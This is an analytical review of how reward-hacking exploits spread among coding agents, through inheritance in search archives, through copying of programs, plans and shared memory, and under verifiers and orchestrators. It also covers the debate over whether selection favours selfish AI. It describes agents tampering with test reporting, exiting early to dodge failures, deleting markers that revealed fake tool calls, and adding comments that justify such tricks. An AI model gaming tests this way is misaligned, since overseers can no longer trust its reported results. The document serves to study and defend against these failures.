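Every request for code from the final agent also includes a warning that private data will decide the score and an instruction to write robust solutions. This could lower μ. The agent also has a rule against picking solutions with unusually high scores, but that rule can't explain the decline because it never changed a choice in a replay of the test runs.

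The final agent's code also patches one task's scoring script, which crashed on all its test cases whenever a single case failed. The patch seems legitimate and has no obvious connection with the kernels, but an agent that can patch a scoring script could also tamper with one.

The evidence for the decline is limited. A difference of at least nine pairs would arise by chance roughly one time in 20 if the 38 pairs were independent, and they probably aren't fully independent because they involve related kernels. The final agent beat the human-designed one by only three pairs, which could easily be chance. The rate would also fall if an agent produced fewer kernels that ran faster by themselves. All three tested agents come from one lineage, so this result shows that exploits can become rarer under selection, not that they usually do. Private grades also improved in two further runs of AIDE²,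 and testing the agents from those runs on the same kernels would show whether the decline repeats.

### Selection for exploits the detector misses

A detector may change which exploits spread by giving an advantage to those it seldom catches. Suppose a blatant exploit has a w of 8, a subtle one has a w of 2, and each offspring keeps its parent's exploit with probability 0.9. Without a detector, the blatant exploit grows faster. If the detector catches 90 per cent of blatant exploits and 10 per cent of subtle ones, their growth factors become 0.72 and 1.62. If the programs that can still become parents start with 95 blatant exploits and 5 subtle ones, after five generations there would be about 18 blatant and 56 subtle, as long as both remained rare in the archive. The number of programs flagged could fall during this time, which would make the detector look successful.

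Researchers have found that detectors have the kind of blind spots this requires. In the transcript benchmark, models missed more exploits that depend on the meaning of the task than exploits visible in the form of the code. When Liu and colleagues asked a model to criticise its own strategies, it flagged only 37 per cent of the loopholes found by reinforcement learning. It reliably flagged strategies that raised explicit legal or ethical issues, but often missed loopholes that came from ambiguous procedures or interactions between institutions. At that catch rate, an exploit with a w of 4 and a q of 0.9 would still grow by a factor of 2.3 per generation.

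These results show that some exploits are harder to detect, but not that selection makes the harder ones more common over a run. Strategies became subtler later in the 100-iteration runs, but they were also under pressure from written patches, and the model's weights were changing, so selection may not have been the cause. Vesper's experiments could have tested this directly, but they did not measure how many exploits the detector missed in early and late generations.

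Testing whether selection favours exploits that the detector misses would require a second method without the same blind spots. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares held-out tests, model judges, checks for edited test files and human review, and finds that some are better for limiting errors caused by reward hacking and others for finding every instance of it. Researchers would need the second kind, and would apply it to random samples of unflagged programs from the start, middle and end of a run. If selection favours these exploits, their share of the samples should rise during the run even though the detector stays the same.

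## Can an exploit pass between agents that are not parent and offspring?

An exploit can pass to an unrelated agent that reads a program, plan or note containing it. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 five programs from an agent that habitually exploited its tests, and 73.6 per cent of the programs Claude then wrote contained an exploit. Other models almost never copied an exploit. Whether an exploit keeps spreading from agent to agent depends on how many programs each agent reads, how readily it adopts an exploit, and how often honest programs pass the test.

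### Copying compared with inheritance

An offspring starts with its parent's exploit already in its code. An agent that copies from a contemporary starts from its own program or from nothing, so it has to write the exploit in. Such an agent is therefore less likely than an offspring to end up with the exploit.

But copying can reach many more agents. A program in a shared folder can influence every agent that opens it, even one that uses a different language model or works on a different task.

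Some recent searches deliberately add channels between agents, beyond the archive entries that AlphaEvolve shows in its prompts. In *CORAL* (2026), agents work at the same time and share a folder of earlier attempts, notes and reusable tools. Every agent can read all the notes, though some fail to. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) pools the records of a whole group of parents, including the edits to their code, and each agent in the group draws on that pool when it modifies itself. In *Organon* (2026), an agent designs the memory for its own search. On five tasks, the agent's design stored the code of the best programs from outside the parent's lineage, or the reasoning behind them, so that useful mechanisms could pass between lineages. An exploit that looks like a useful mechanism could pass between them in the same way.

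### Training agents to exploit a test

Hu and colleagues, a team from Meta and Duke University, published their study in September 2026. They first built agents that reliably exploited a test, using four small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They trained each model on about 47,000 invented documents that described several ways to trick the test software and called these tricks misaligned. After some ordinary instruction training, the models went through reinforcement learning on hard programming problems, with a reward for passing a flawed evaluator, and all four learned to exploit it.

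Two of these became the source agents. One, built on Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, mainly changed how the test software reported its results, which we call the reporting exploit. The other, built on Gemma-3-12B, mainly ended the test run before a failure could be recorded, which we call the early-exit exploit.

The targets were fourteen models that had not gone through this training, and each attempted 163 problems three times. Before writing a program, the target read three, five or ten of a source agent's passing programs. These were written for other problems, so the target could borrow a technique but not an answer. Its instructions described the programs as earlier work by its team that had passed the automatic tests. The instructions did not forbid exploits, and they mentioned the feature of the test set-up that the reporting exploit uses.

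A program counted as a confirmed exploit only if an automatic check found one of three known tricks in its code and the program passed the flawed evaluator but failed a strict one. The strict evaluator called the program directly and compared its answers with the correct ones, so none of the three tricks worked on it. This rule excludes correct programs that contain an unnecessary trick. Hu and colleagues read 400 of the confirmed cases and agreed with every label. The rule misses other kinds of exploit, such as programs that store the expected answers, so the rates may be too low.

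### How often the targets copied

Given five programs from the agent that used the reporting exploit, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote exploits 73.6 per cent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.0 per cent, Claude Opus 5 15.7 per cent and GPT-5.5 0.2 per cent. Of the eight open-weight targets, Qwen3-235B wrote exploits 25.2 per cent of the time and Qwen3.8-27B 12.7 per cent, while the other six stayed below 1 per cent.

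The early-exit exploit spread less than the reporting exploit. Gemini 3.1 Pro adopted it 28.0 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 15.2 per cent and Claude Opus 5 9.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that the two exploits spread differently because of the form of their code. The reporting exploit sits in a separate file that looks like ordinary testing equipment, while a bare command to stop the program has no obvious connection with the problem.

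Some models copied more when given more examples. When the number of example programs with the reporting exploit increased from three to ten, the copying rate rose from 9.2 to 40.9 per cent for Qwen3-235B and from 51.5 to 84.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. For Claude Opus 5, it barely changed, from 15.1 to 17.4 per cent.

Control experiments suggest that the targets copied the exploits from what they read. Source agents that had only the documents or only the reinforcement learning rarely wrote exploits, and no target that read their programs exceeded 2.1 per cent. The source's training was not essential, since a Gemma agent that was instead told to use the early-exit exploit and encourage others to use it passed it on about as often as the trained one.

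### Capability and willingness

To copy an exploit, an agent has to understand the trick well enough to rebuild it and be inclined to use it. A low copying rate can come from a lack of either. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's rate may have stayed near zero because the model could not work out what the extra file did. If so, a more capable model that is equally inclined to follow the rules might copy more.

GPT-5.5 is among the strongest targets, so inability is unlikely to explain its rate of 0.2 per cent. In another experiment, a target whose first program failed saw the error output and could revise the program up to eight times. When GPT-5.5's first program failed, it went on to use an exploit in 14.5 per cent of cases if it had read three programs with the reporting exploit, and in 24.9 per cent if it had read ten. It was therefore able to write the exploit, but seldom did so until an honest attempt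 had failed.

Feedback raised the rate for other cautious models too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.8 to 12.8 per cent with three programs, and Claude Opus 5 from 15.1 to 48.4 per cent. The rates with and without feedback are not directly comparable, because the feedback rate covers only problems on which the first attempt failed, which are harder on average, and counts a case if any of several revisions contains an exploit. For Claude Opus 4.7 the rate fell from 51.5 to 26.6 per cent, probably because many of the cases in which it would exploit had already passed on the first attempt and were no longer counted.

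### Plans and shared memory

An exploit can also spread through written plans. Hu and colleagues had the source agents write plans in plain language for other models to carry out, although the sources had been trained only as coders. In about 68 per cent of its plans, the Qwen source told the coder to use the reporting exploit, and in nearly all of those it stated openly that the aim was to get around the tests. The Gemma source proposed an exploit in 31 per cent of its plans and disguised about a third of these as legitimate steps.

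In a separate experiment on shared memory, a source agent and a target agent solved the same series of 12 problems. After each problem, both agents' programs and test results went into a memory that the target could read before the next problem. The table gives the share of the target's programs that contained a confirmed exploit when the source was the Qwen agent. In the plan column, each target had one attempt per problem.

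| Target | Five programs (%) | One plan (%) | Shared memory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 73.6 | 6.4 | 28.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.0 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.2 | 10.0 | 16.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.7 | 0.2 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 | 10.2 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2 | Not tested | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0 | 12.9 | 0.0 |

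Much of the order reversed when the exploit came through a plan instead of code. Llama-3.3-70B never copied the exploit from code but followed a plan to use it 16 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 40.9 per cent when Llama could keep trying and the planner could revise the plan after each failure. Llama could evidently write the exploit once it was described, but a plan is also an instruction, so it may have changed the model's willingness as well. Claude Opus 4.7 used the exploit less often from a plan than from code, perhaps because an explicit plan to get around the tests is easier to recognise as cheating than a file that looks routine. With an ordinary planner, the rates were zero or close to it for every target.

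Every model in the table that copied from code did so less often from shared memory than from five chosen programs. One likely reason is that exploits make up a smaller part of what the target reads, because the memory starts out empty and later also holds failed attempts and the target's own honest programs. There were exceptions outside the table. Qwen3-235B, for example, copied the early-exit exploit more often from shared memory (19.7 per cent) than from five programs (12.1 per cent).

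### When no honest program can pass

The source agents in the Meta and Duke study had special training, but *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested ordinary released models. It gave them problems where one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, and the instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests. An honest agent could submit a correct program that failed that test, or stop and report the fault.

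Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent exploited the test. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94 per cent exploited it after seeing a teammate's exploit marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those that had seen only honest work. In the first experiment, every exploiting agent wrote its own version of the code, so a search for matching text would have missed the copying. It shows up only in the comparison with agents that had not seen an exploit.

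Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an exploit. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted exploit, so it had understood the problem. All the OpenAI models Vaid tested copied more after seeing an accepted exploit. In the Meta and Duke study, however, an OpenAI model had the lowest rate of the closed models and an earlier Claude had the highest. The two studies differ in the exploits, the rules and whether honest work could succeed, so neither supports a general ranking of companies' models.

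Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, in which each agent read the latest programs of six neighbours. One planted agent exploited the test in every round. Where honest agents posted no warnings, the share of exploiting agents rose to 30 per cent by the fourth round after the exploit appeared. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with an exploiting neighbour exploited the test, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Some of this may not have been copying, because seeing honest teammates fail can also lead agents to exploit the test. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent did so after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the record was empty.

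On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks used an exploit. An exploit written for one wrong test answer is useless on the next problem, whereas the reporting exploit works on any problem the same software tests. The habit of exploiting did carry over in a different experiment, in which one agent solved two problems in a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted exploit on the first problem, 70 per cent exploited the second, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. The notes therefore passed on little of the habit in this case, although a note that described a reusable trick might pass on more.

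### The propagation factor

Hu and colleagues derive a condition under which an exploit keeps spreading after its source has left. In their model, agents work one after another, and each reads k reference programs drawn at random from the previous agent's passing programs before writing its own.

Let x be the share of exploiting programs among those handed over. Let θ (theta) be the probability that an agent writes an exploit after reading exactly one exploiting reference, and u the probability that it passes honestly when none of its references has an exploit. While x is small, the chance that one of the k references contains the exploit is about kx, and the chance that two do is negligible. About kxθ of the agent's attempts therefore produce an exploit, and about u of them pass honestly. Dividing the first by the second gives the exploit's share at the next hand-over, which is x multiplied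 by the propagation factor

R = kθ/u

Suppose each agent reads five programs and adopts an exploit from a single example one time in ten, so k is 5 and θ is 0.1. On hard problems, where honest attempts pass 30 per cent of the time, R is 0.5/0.3, or 1.67, and a 1 per cent share grows to about 1.7 per cent at the next hand-over. On easy problems, where they pass 90 per cent of the time, R is 0.56 and the share falls to about 0.6 per cent. The agent is equally likely to adopt the exploit in both cases, but many more of its honest attempts pass on the easy problems, and these dilute the exploit.

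The theorem rests on several assumptions:

- The agent draws its references independently and with equal chances, and may draw the same program twice.
- The agent's response depends only on how many of its references contain the exploit, and the probabilities stay the same at every hand-over.
- No agent invents the exploit without seeing it, which corresponds to an invention rate, μ, of zero.
- Some honest programs pass, so u is above zero.

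Vaid's teams break the last two. No program could pass the faulty test without exploiting it, and a third of the agents did so in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced most of these inventions to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that a program would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

R also describes only how an exploit spreads while it is rare. An exploit with an R of 0.5 would die out if it started rare, but it might persist if it were already common. Suppose that agents that read five exploiting references wrote exploits 90 per cent of the time and passed honestly 5 per cent of the time. If every reference in one set contained the exploit, about 95 per cent of the references in the next set would contain it too.

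### How R compares with qw

Both R and qw give the factor by which a rare exploit's share changes in one step, and the share grows if the factor is above 1. With a single reference, R is θ/u, where the adoption probability θ replaces the retention rate and 1/u replaces the reproductive advantage. If only 30 per cent of honest attempts pass, an exploit that always passes is 3.3 times as likely to reach the next agent as an honest attempt. With two references, R has the same form as 2cw, the factor for prompts that show two programs.

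Copying can work with a low adoption rate because there are more references. An inherited exploit with an advantage of 3.3 needs a retention rate above 30 per cent to grow. With the same honest success rate and five references, a copied exploit needs an adoption rate above 6 per cent. However, R may not rise in proportion to k, because one exploiting program among ten may be less likely to be adopted than one among three.

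When a search allows both inheritance and copying, their effects add up while the exploit is rare. An exploit with a qw of 0.8 would die out if it spread only by inheritance. But if each prompt also shows three random programs from the archive, and the model adopts an exploit it is shown 10 per cent of the time, copying adds 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The total is 1.1, so the exploit grows by 10 per cent per generation.

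### What happened along chains of agents

Hu and colleagues also ran chains of six agents built on the same model. Only the first agent read the source's programs, and each later agent read passing programs from the one before it. Nobody removed the exploits between agents. On the full set of problems, honest programs generally diluted the exploits from one agent to the next, as the formula predicts for a high u.

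They then restricted each chain to hard problems, which the model had solved honestly in at most four of eight trial attempts. The reporting exploit stayed common among Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 agents. In several other chains it became less common but did not disappear. The early-exit exploit persisted among Claude Opus 5 agents. Among Gemini 3.1 Pro agents it became much more common along the chain, whether they read three, five or ten programs at a time.

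The exploiting programs also changed. In the Gemini chains, more and more of them included comments justifying the early exit, and Claude Opus 4.8 rated these comments as increasingly persuasive. Later agents also placed the exploit inside otherwise normal code. When Hu and colleagues used the sixth Gemini agent as a new source, it spread the exploit far more effectively than the original Gemma source had. With five programs, the exploit rate rose from 12.1 to 66.9 per cent for Qwen3-235B, from 28.0 to 68.9 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 15.2 to 41.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7. It reached only 1.8 per cent for GPT-5.5.

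Separate measurements of θ and u fit this pattern. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard problems, R was 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the exploiting reference contained a justification and below 1 when it did not. R was also below 1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the full set of problems and for Gemini 3.5 Flash on both sets, and the exploit declined in those chains.

If readers copy a justified exploit more often, the justified version will become more common even though nobody rewarded the agents for persuasive comments, much as a version with a higher retention rate would in an archive. Gemini may also add explanations to whatever it copies, which would produce the same trend without any selection. The gap in R does not prove that the comments caused the copying, because the two groups of references might differ in other ways. The gap does show that θ can change along a chain, contrary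 to the theorem's assumption. Hu and colleagues prove a second theorem that allows for such changes and gives a number of attempts per agent that makes chance extinction unlikely if the exploit tends to grow.

Hu and colleagues also tested dilution directly by mixing extra honest programs into the pool that Gemini 3.1 Pro agents handed over on hard problems. From their estimates of θ and u, they calculated that growth should stop once the added programs made up about 53 per cent of the candidates. The exploit grew with no added programs, persisted at 36 per cent, and declined at 53 and 69 per cent. At 69 per cent, all three chains had stopped passing on exploits by the third agent. This is good evidence for the role of u, although it comes from one model and one exploit.

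### Code review

Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of review on coders that received plans from the Qwen source. In the first, each coder had to check before submitting whether its program solved the problem or only got around the tests, and rewrite it if necessary. This check reduced the use of exploits by every coder they tested, but most still used some. A model may judge its own exploits too leniently. In a related test, a small model trained under a warning against exploits still recognised the tricks as exploits when asked about them in general. But when asked about using one itself, it more often described the trick as a way to prevent cheating.

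The second kind of review used a separate model, a verifier, to accept or reject each program. Verifiers blocked most exploits. Most verifiers let more exploits through when their input also included a message that all the tests had passed, so the evaluator's errors made the review less reliable too. When rejections were sent back to the planner and coder as feedback, every verifier reduced the number of exploits in the final submissions, and several brought it to zero or nearly zero. The strictest verifiers also rejected some correct solutions.

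Those rejections waste work and also help an exploit spread, because honest programs dilute it. A verifier that checks programs before the next agent sees them multiplies R by the fraction of exploits it accepts divided by the fraction of honest programs it accepts. If R is 3.40, a verifier that accepts 20 per cent of exploits and 80 per cent of honest programs lowers it to 0.85, and the exploit dies out. If the verifier accepts the same share of exploits but only 40 per cent of honest programs, R is 1.7 and the exploit still spreads. Hu and colleagues derived this rule but did not test verifiers in their chains.

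The rule also depends on agents not seeing rejected programs. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 exploits, but the rejected programs stayed in the shared record with their labels. Of the 172 agents that then read the record, 59 used an exploit. A note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.

Warnings from other agents worked better if they came early. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule in the team's chat, 20 per cent of agents still used the exploit if the record had no labels, compared with 82 per cent if the record showed the exploit as accepted. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected programs would stop the copying. In a search with a shared folder, barring a flagged program from becoming a parent would end its lineage, but other agents could still copy it.

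## What do these measurements say about deployed agent populations?

The archives show that an exploit can spread even when people control every step of the selection, as long as they select by a faulty score. They don't show how fast an exploit would spread in a population of deployed agents, where developers decide what to release, customers decide what to use, and either may notice a problem. Fears about such populations rest mostly on an argument from biology.

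### The case that selection favours selfish AI

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI development will meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: there will be many AI systems, some will do better than others, and developers will keep and copy some features more than others. He predicts that competing companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents they can get and leave more and more decisions to them. He expects that these agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". In nature, altruism evolves mainly among relatives or between individuals that can return a favour, and he doubts that such circumstances will exist for AI systems far more capable than people.

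In this argument, "selfish" means furthering one's own propagation at the expense of others, as the textbook AI Safety Book defines it. An agent can be selfish in this sense without wishing to survive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret. Its behaviour counts as selfish because it reduces human control. By the textbook's definition, the scheduler that drops jobs is selfish too, since it takes parent slots from honest schedulers. The spread of exploits therefore supports the argument in this sense of "selfish", but leaves open whether selection would produce agents that seek power.

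Hendrycks offers one historical trend in support, the move over recent decades from fairly transparent symbolic programs to opaque deep learning systems. This trend suggests that developers accept opacity in return for performance, not that they or their customers prefer deceptive agents. The argument also relies on the assumption that deception gives an agent a reproductive advantage, w, above 1, which depends on how often people detect the deception.

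The same is true of safety features that reduce performance. If agents without a slow safety check gain 10 per cent more successors than agents with it, the ratio of unchecked to checked agents grows 2.6-fold in ten generations. If customers or regulators require the check, the ratio doesn't grow.

### Agents that change themselves

*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that update their own model, memory, tools or code. It includes an agent only if some measure of success guides the agent's changes, the changes outlast a single session, and no person has to approve each one. It classes ChatGPT as a static agent that meets none of these conditions, so the survey's warnings apply directly to only some of the agents in use.

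Lin and colleagues argue that in a self-updating agent, a corrupted memory can distort the signal that guides the next change, which then lets in more corruption. Agents that share knowledge can pass the damage on, and selection among them can spread it through the population. Lin and colleagues divide the possible attacks into 25 combinations of component and stage of operation, and rate 17 as critical because no effective defence exists. These ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates.

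All 40 attack payloads they tested persisted in Hermes, an open-source framework designed around self-modification, and its security scanner stopped at most one. If exploits persisted as reliably, the retention rate, q, would be close to 1 in that framework. The result can't be used to estimate the invention rate, μ, because the researchers supplied the payloads, or w, because persisting in an agent doesn't bring a payload more users or descendants.

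### Breeding under human control

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition to show that selection applies to AI, then draws a conclusion that follows only for blind selection, where nobody chooses the winners. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems fit this because developers decide which ones to build, release and withdraw.

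Boudry and Friederich stress that domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous, either. Aviation became safer while airlines competed, because passengers and regulators demanded safety. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has more uses and its workings are opaque. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could become dominant and resist being switched off if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for many generations.

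The archives of program search are domesticated in this sense, since people write the selection rules and can stop the runs. Unwanted programs can still thrive in them. The scheduler that drops jobs had the highest fitness in the archive, although the engineer didn't want it, and in the worst search of the IBM audit, a real exploit of this kind accounted for more than a third of the candidates. The scheduler is a counterexample to a prediction by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, quoted by Boudry and Friederich, that a system "that didn't do what we want would be severely unfit and soon die out". Selection favors what breeders measure, which may not be what they want. A dog that bites its owner is plainly a failure, but a program with an exploit looks like a success because it scores well.

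Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that understands how people select it and hides its true aims. They answer that such an AI must already be selfish, so selection can't explain where its selfishness came from. A Darwinian explanation would require each generation to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever responding effectively.

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), one agent reached a perfect score after two modifications by removing the markers that would have revealed imitated tool calls. Selecting only for high scores would favour that change whether or not the agent had any aim of its own. Careless selection can therefore favour deceptive behaviour in agents that are not selfish to begin with. This is a much narrower claim than Hendrycks's, because disabling a check is not the same as seeking power.

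### The dispute in 2026

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry says this is close to his own distinction, but he thinks the ecosystem scenario is further off than they suggest.

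The two sides also disagree about how safe breeding is. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reproduces a diagram from the paper that contrasts breeding animals with breeding AI. Animal breeders selected traits that didn't affect their control over the animals' reproduction, but AI developers will probably select for cognitive ability, which may make control harder.

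In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues add that developers can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Arithmetic supports this, since a system that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass all of 1,000 tests about 90% of the time, but would fail about 100 times in a million uses. Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting security flaws. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it could lead to the ecosystem scenario.

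In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that breeders have always judged animals by outward traits, without understanding their genetics. But his paper with Friederich also mentions potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active. Müller and colleagues worry about this kind of hidden failure.

Boudry also argues that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. In effect, he claims that deception has a w of 1. That may be true of a chatbot whose developer would build the next version from it regardless, but it would be false if the developer trained several candidates and released the one that scored best on a test that a deceptive answer could pass.

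The evidence is mixed on whether greater ability leads to more exploits. More capable models can write more complicated exploits, but GPT-5.5 rarely copied them, and exploits became less common as AIDE²'s research agents improved. There is more agreement on the ecosystem scenario. Boudry supports Müller and colleagues' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

### How deployment changes w, q and μ

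None of the studies described here measured w, q or μ among deployed agents. The effects in the table are inferences from how the two kinds of population work.

| Feature | Archive | Deployed agents | Likely effect compared with an archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reproduces | Programs that the search code picks, usually by score | Versions that developers build on | Lowers w within a product line; may raise it when developers compare candidates |
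| What is copied | Program text, with an edit in each generation | Identical copies within a version; retrained models and revised code between versions | Raises q within a version; could raise or lower it between versions |
| Generation time | Often minutes or hours | Often weeks or months | None directly, but allows more time for detection, which lowers w |
| Fitness | The evaluator's score | Sales, ratings, price, benchmark results | Usually lowers w |
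| Detection | Rare unless the search includes a detector | Complaints, failures in use, audits | Lowers w for exploits with visible consequences |
| Underlying models | Often one model writes all the edits | A few models run very many agents | Leaves average μ unchanged, but inventions affect many agents at once |

A company usually develops its next agent from its latest one, however popular the older versions were. Within one product line, this resembles the version of the DGM that always modified its most recent agent, so an exploit that raises an agent's score doesn't give it more descendants. But scores do matter when the company compares candidates before a release. If it trains 20 candidates and releases the one with the highest benchmark score, it will always release a candidate whose exploit earns the top score, as under greedy selection.

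Customers also select agents when they switch products, but a benchmark score is only one of their reasons for switching. Suppose an exploit raises an agent's score by 20 per cent but its number of successors by only 2 per cent. With a w of 1.02, the exploit would need a retention rate above 98 per cent to become more common by inheritance.

Retention of exploits is almost perfect within a model version because every customer receives the same model and instructions. Retraining for the next version may remove an exploit, or the same flawed test may reward it again. An exploit that depends on the code around the model could survive even if the model is completely replaced.

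Longer generations slow an exploit in calendar time. An exploit with a w of 1.5 and perfect retention would take 12 generations to go from 1 per cent of a population to half. That is two hours if a generation lasts ten minutes and three years if it lasts three months. Longer generations also leave more time for repairs. If developers removed the exploit from a fifth of the affected products each month, about half would still have it after three months. The growth factor would then fall from 1.5 to 0.77, so the exploit would become rarer.

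These repairs require someone to notice the exploit. A customer whose scheduler drops 90 jobs will complain the same day, but a program that passes its tests and gives wrong answers only in unusual cases may go unnoticed for years. Deployment therefore selects against conspicuous exploits much more strongly than against obscure ones, as a detector with blind spots does.

The small number of underlying models makes the spread of exploits harder to predict. Suppose 1,000 agents run on four equally common models, and each model has an independent 1 per cent chance of learning an exploit in training. On average, 1 per cent of agents would have it, but there would be a 96 per cent chance that none did and a 4 per cent chance that at least 250 did. If one model learned the exploit, its appearance in 250 agents would look like a rapid spread, even though no agent had passed it to another.

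### When agents choose other agents

Hu and colleagues came closest to testing selection as it might work in deployment. An orchestrator, a language model that assigns work, gave each programming problem to one of four coding agents. One was a small source agent trained to exploit the tests. The other three, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, did not have that training.

The orchestrator saw each agent's earlier programs, its pass rate on the flawed evaluator, and fictitious labels for its size and cost. It was told to get as many problems as possible solved correctly without spending more than necessary. Only the chosen agent attempted the problem, and the result was added to that agent's record.

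As a control, Hu and colleagues replaced the exploiting agent with an ordinary version of the same model under the same labels. Several orchestrators chose the exploiting agent more often than they chose the ordinary one. The preference also appeared when the team removed the size and cost labels and asked only for as many correct solutions as possible. The orchestrators could read earlier programs that contained the exploit, but this did not reliably stop them from choosing the exploiting agent.

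The exploiting agent had extra training that the control lacked, so the exploit may not explain the whole difference. It probably explains most of the difference, because exploits accounted for most of the gap between the source agents' pass rates on the flawed and strict evaluators.

An agent that receives twice as many problems leaves more offspring, and so has a higher w, only if developers build on the agents that get the most use. But as Hu and colleagues point out, extra work can also help an exploit spread by copying when other agents read the results. Suppose the exploiting agent always passes and the others pass honestly half the time. If the exploiting agent receives a quarter of the problems, exploits make up 40 per cent of the passing programs. If it receives half, they make up 67 per cent.

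The second experiment tested selection among finished programs. The exploiting agent and three clean agents (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each attempted the same problem. Another model, the aggregator, then read all four programs and wrote a final version. The programs carried pass or fail labels but not their authors' names. For five of the 14 models used as aggregators, the table shows how often the final version contained a confirmed exploit, counting only problems on which the exploiting agent's program had passed.

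| Aggregator | Reporting exploit, no clean program passed (%) | Reporting exploit, a clean program passed (%) | Early-exit exploit, no clean program passed (%) | Early-exit exploit, a clean program passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.1 | 0.4 | 42.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34.5 | 0.5 | 12.8 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
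| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When a clean program had also passed, exploits survived less than 1 per cent of the time for each of the 14 aggregators. A search that used only the pass labels would have treated the two programs as equal. The aggregators could also compare the code, and they nearly always ended up with an honest solution.

The results without a passing clean program are less certain because, judging by the averages, they seem to come from only about 13 problems for the reporting exploit and 32 for the early-exit exploit. Even when no clean program passed, most aggregators rarely or never kept the exploit. Qwen3-235B never did, although it had copied the reporting exploit in a quarter of its own programs after reading five examples. A model's role can therefore matter as much as its general readiness to exploit a test.

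Deployed agents are most likely to encounter exploits that face no competition from honest solutions when working on problems at the limit of current ability. Customers may also find it hard to tell real solutions from false ones on these problems.

### Spread without offspring

Boudry and Friederich argue that AI developers weaken natural selection by sharing innovations across lineages. Such sharing does make the process less Darwinian, but it doesn't keep an exploit from spreading. An exploit with a propagation factor, R, above 1 becomes more common as agents read one another's work, even if none of them has offspring. Vaid's agents, for example, copied exploits that their teammates had left in a shared record.

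### Which conclusions carry over

Exploits can spread even when people control which agents reproduce, in deployment as in archives, if people choose agents by a measure that an exploit can raise. The growth threshold also applies wherever we can tell which agent descends from which, whatever the values of q and w. The effect of honest competition probably also occurs in deployment, since it appeared in both the chains of agents and the aggregation experiment.

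These numbers do not apply to deployed agent populations. The w of 8.2 in the DGM comes from a formula that no market follows, and the takeover times assume similar rules. The share of exploiting programs in the worst audited search can't be used to predict the share among deployed agents. The 117 transaction-scheduling searches without a winning exploit aren't reassuring either, because deployed agents face many more tests than one search does.

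The archives also do not test whether selection produces a drive for survival or dominance. The exploits in them drop transactions, keep too many tokens or remove markers from a log. These records could support Hendrycks's broader conclusion only if selection had acted on self-preservation or something closely linked to it.

### What field data would show

Researchers would need three kinds of records from deployed agents. Version histories would show which version came from which and what changed, so researchers could count losses and new inventions of an exploit separately. Usage shares would show whether use shifts toward versions with the exploit. Repeated audits would show which versions have the exploit and how often they use it.

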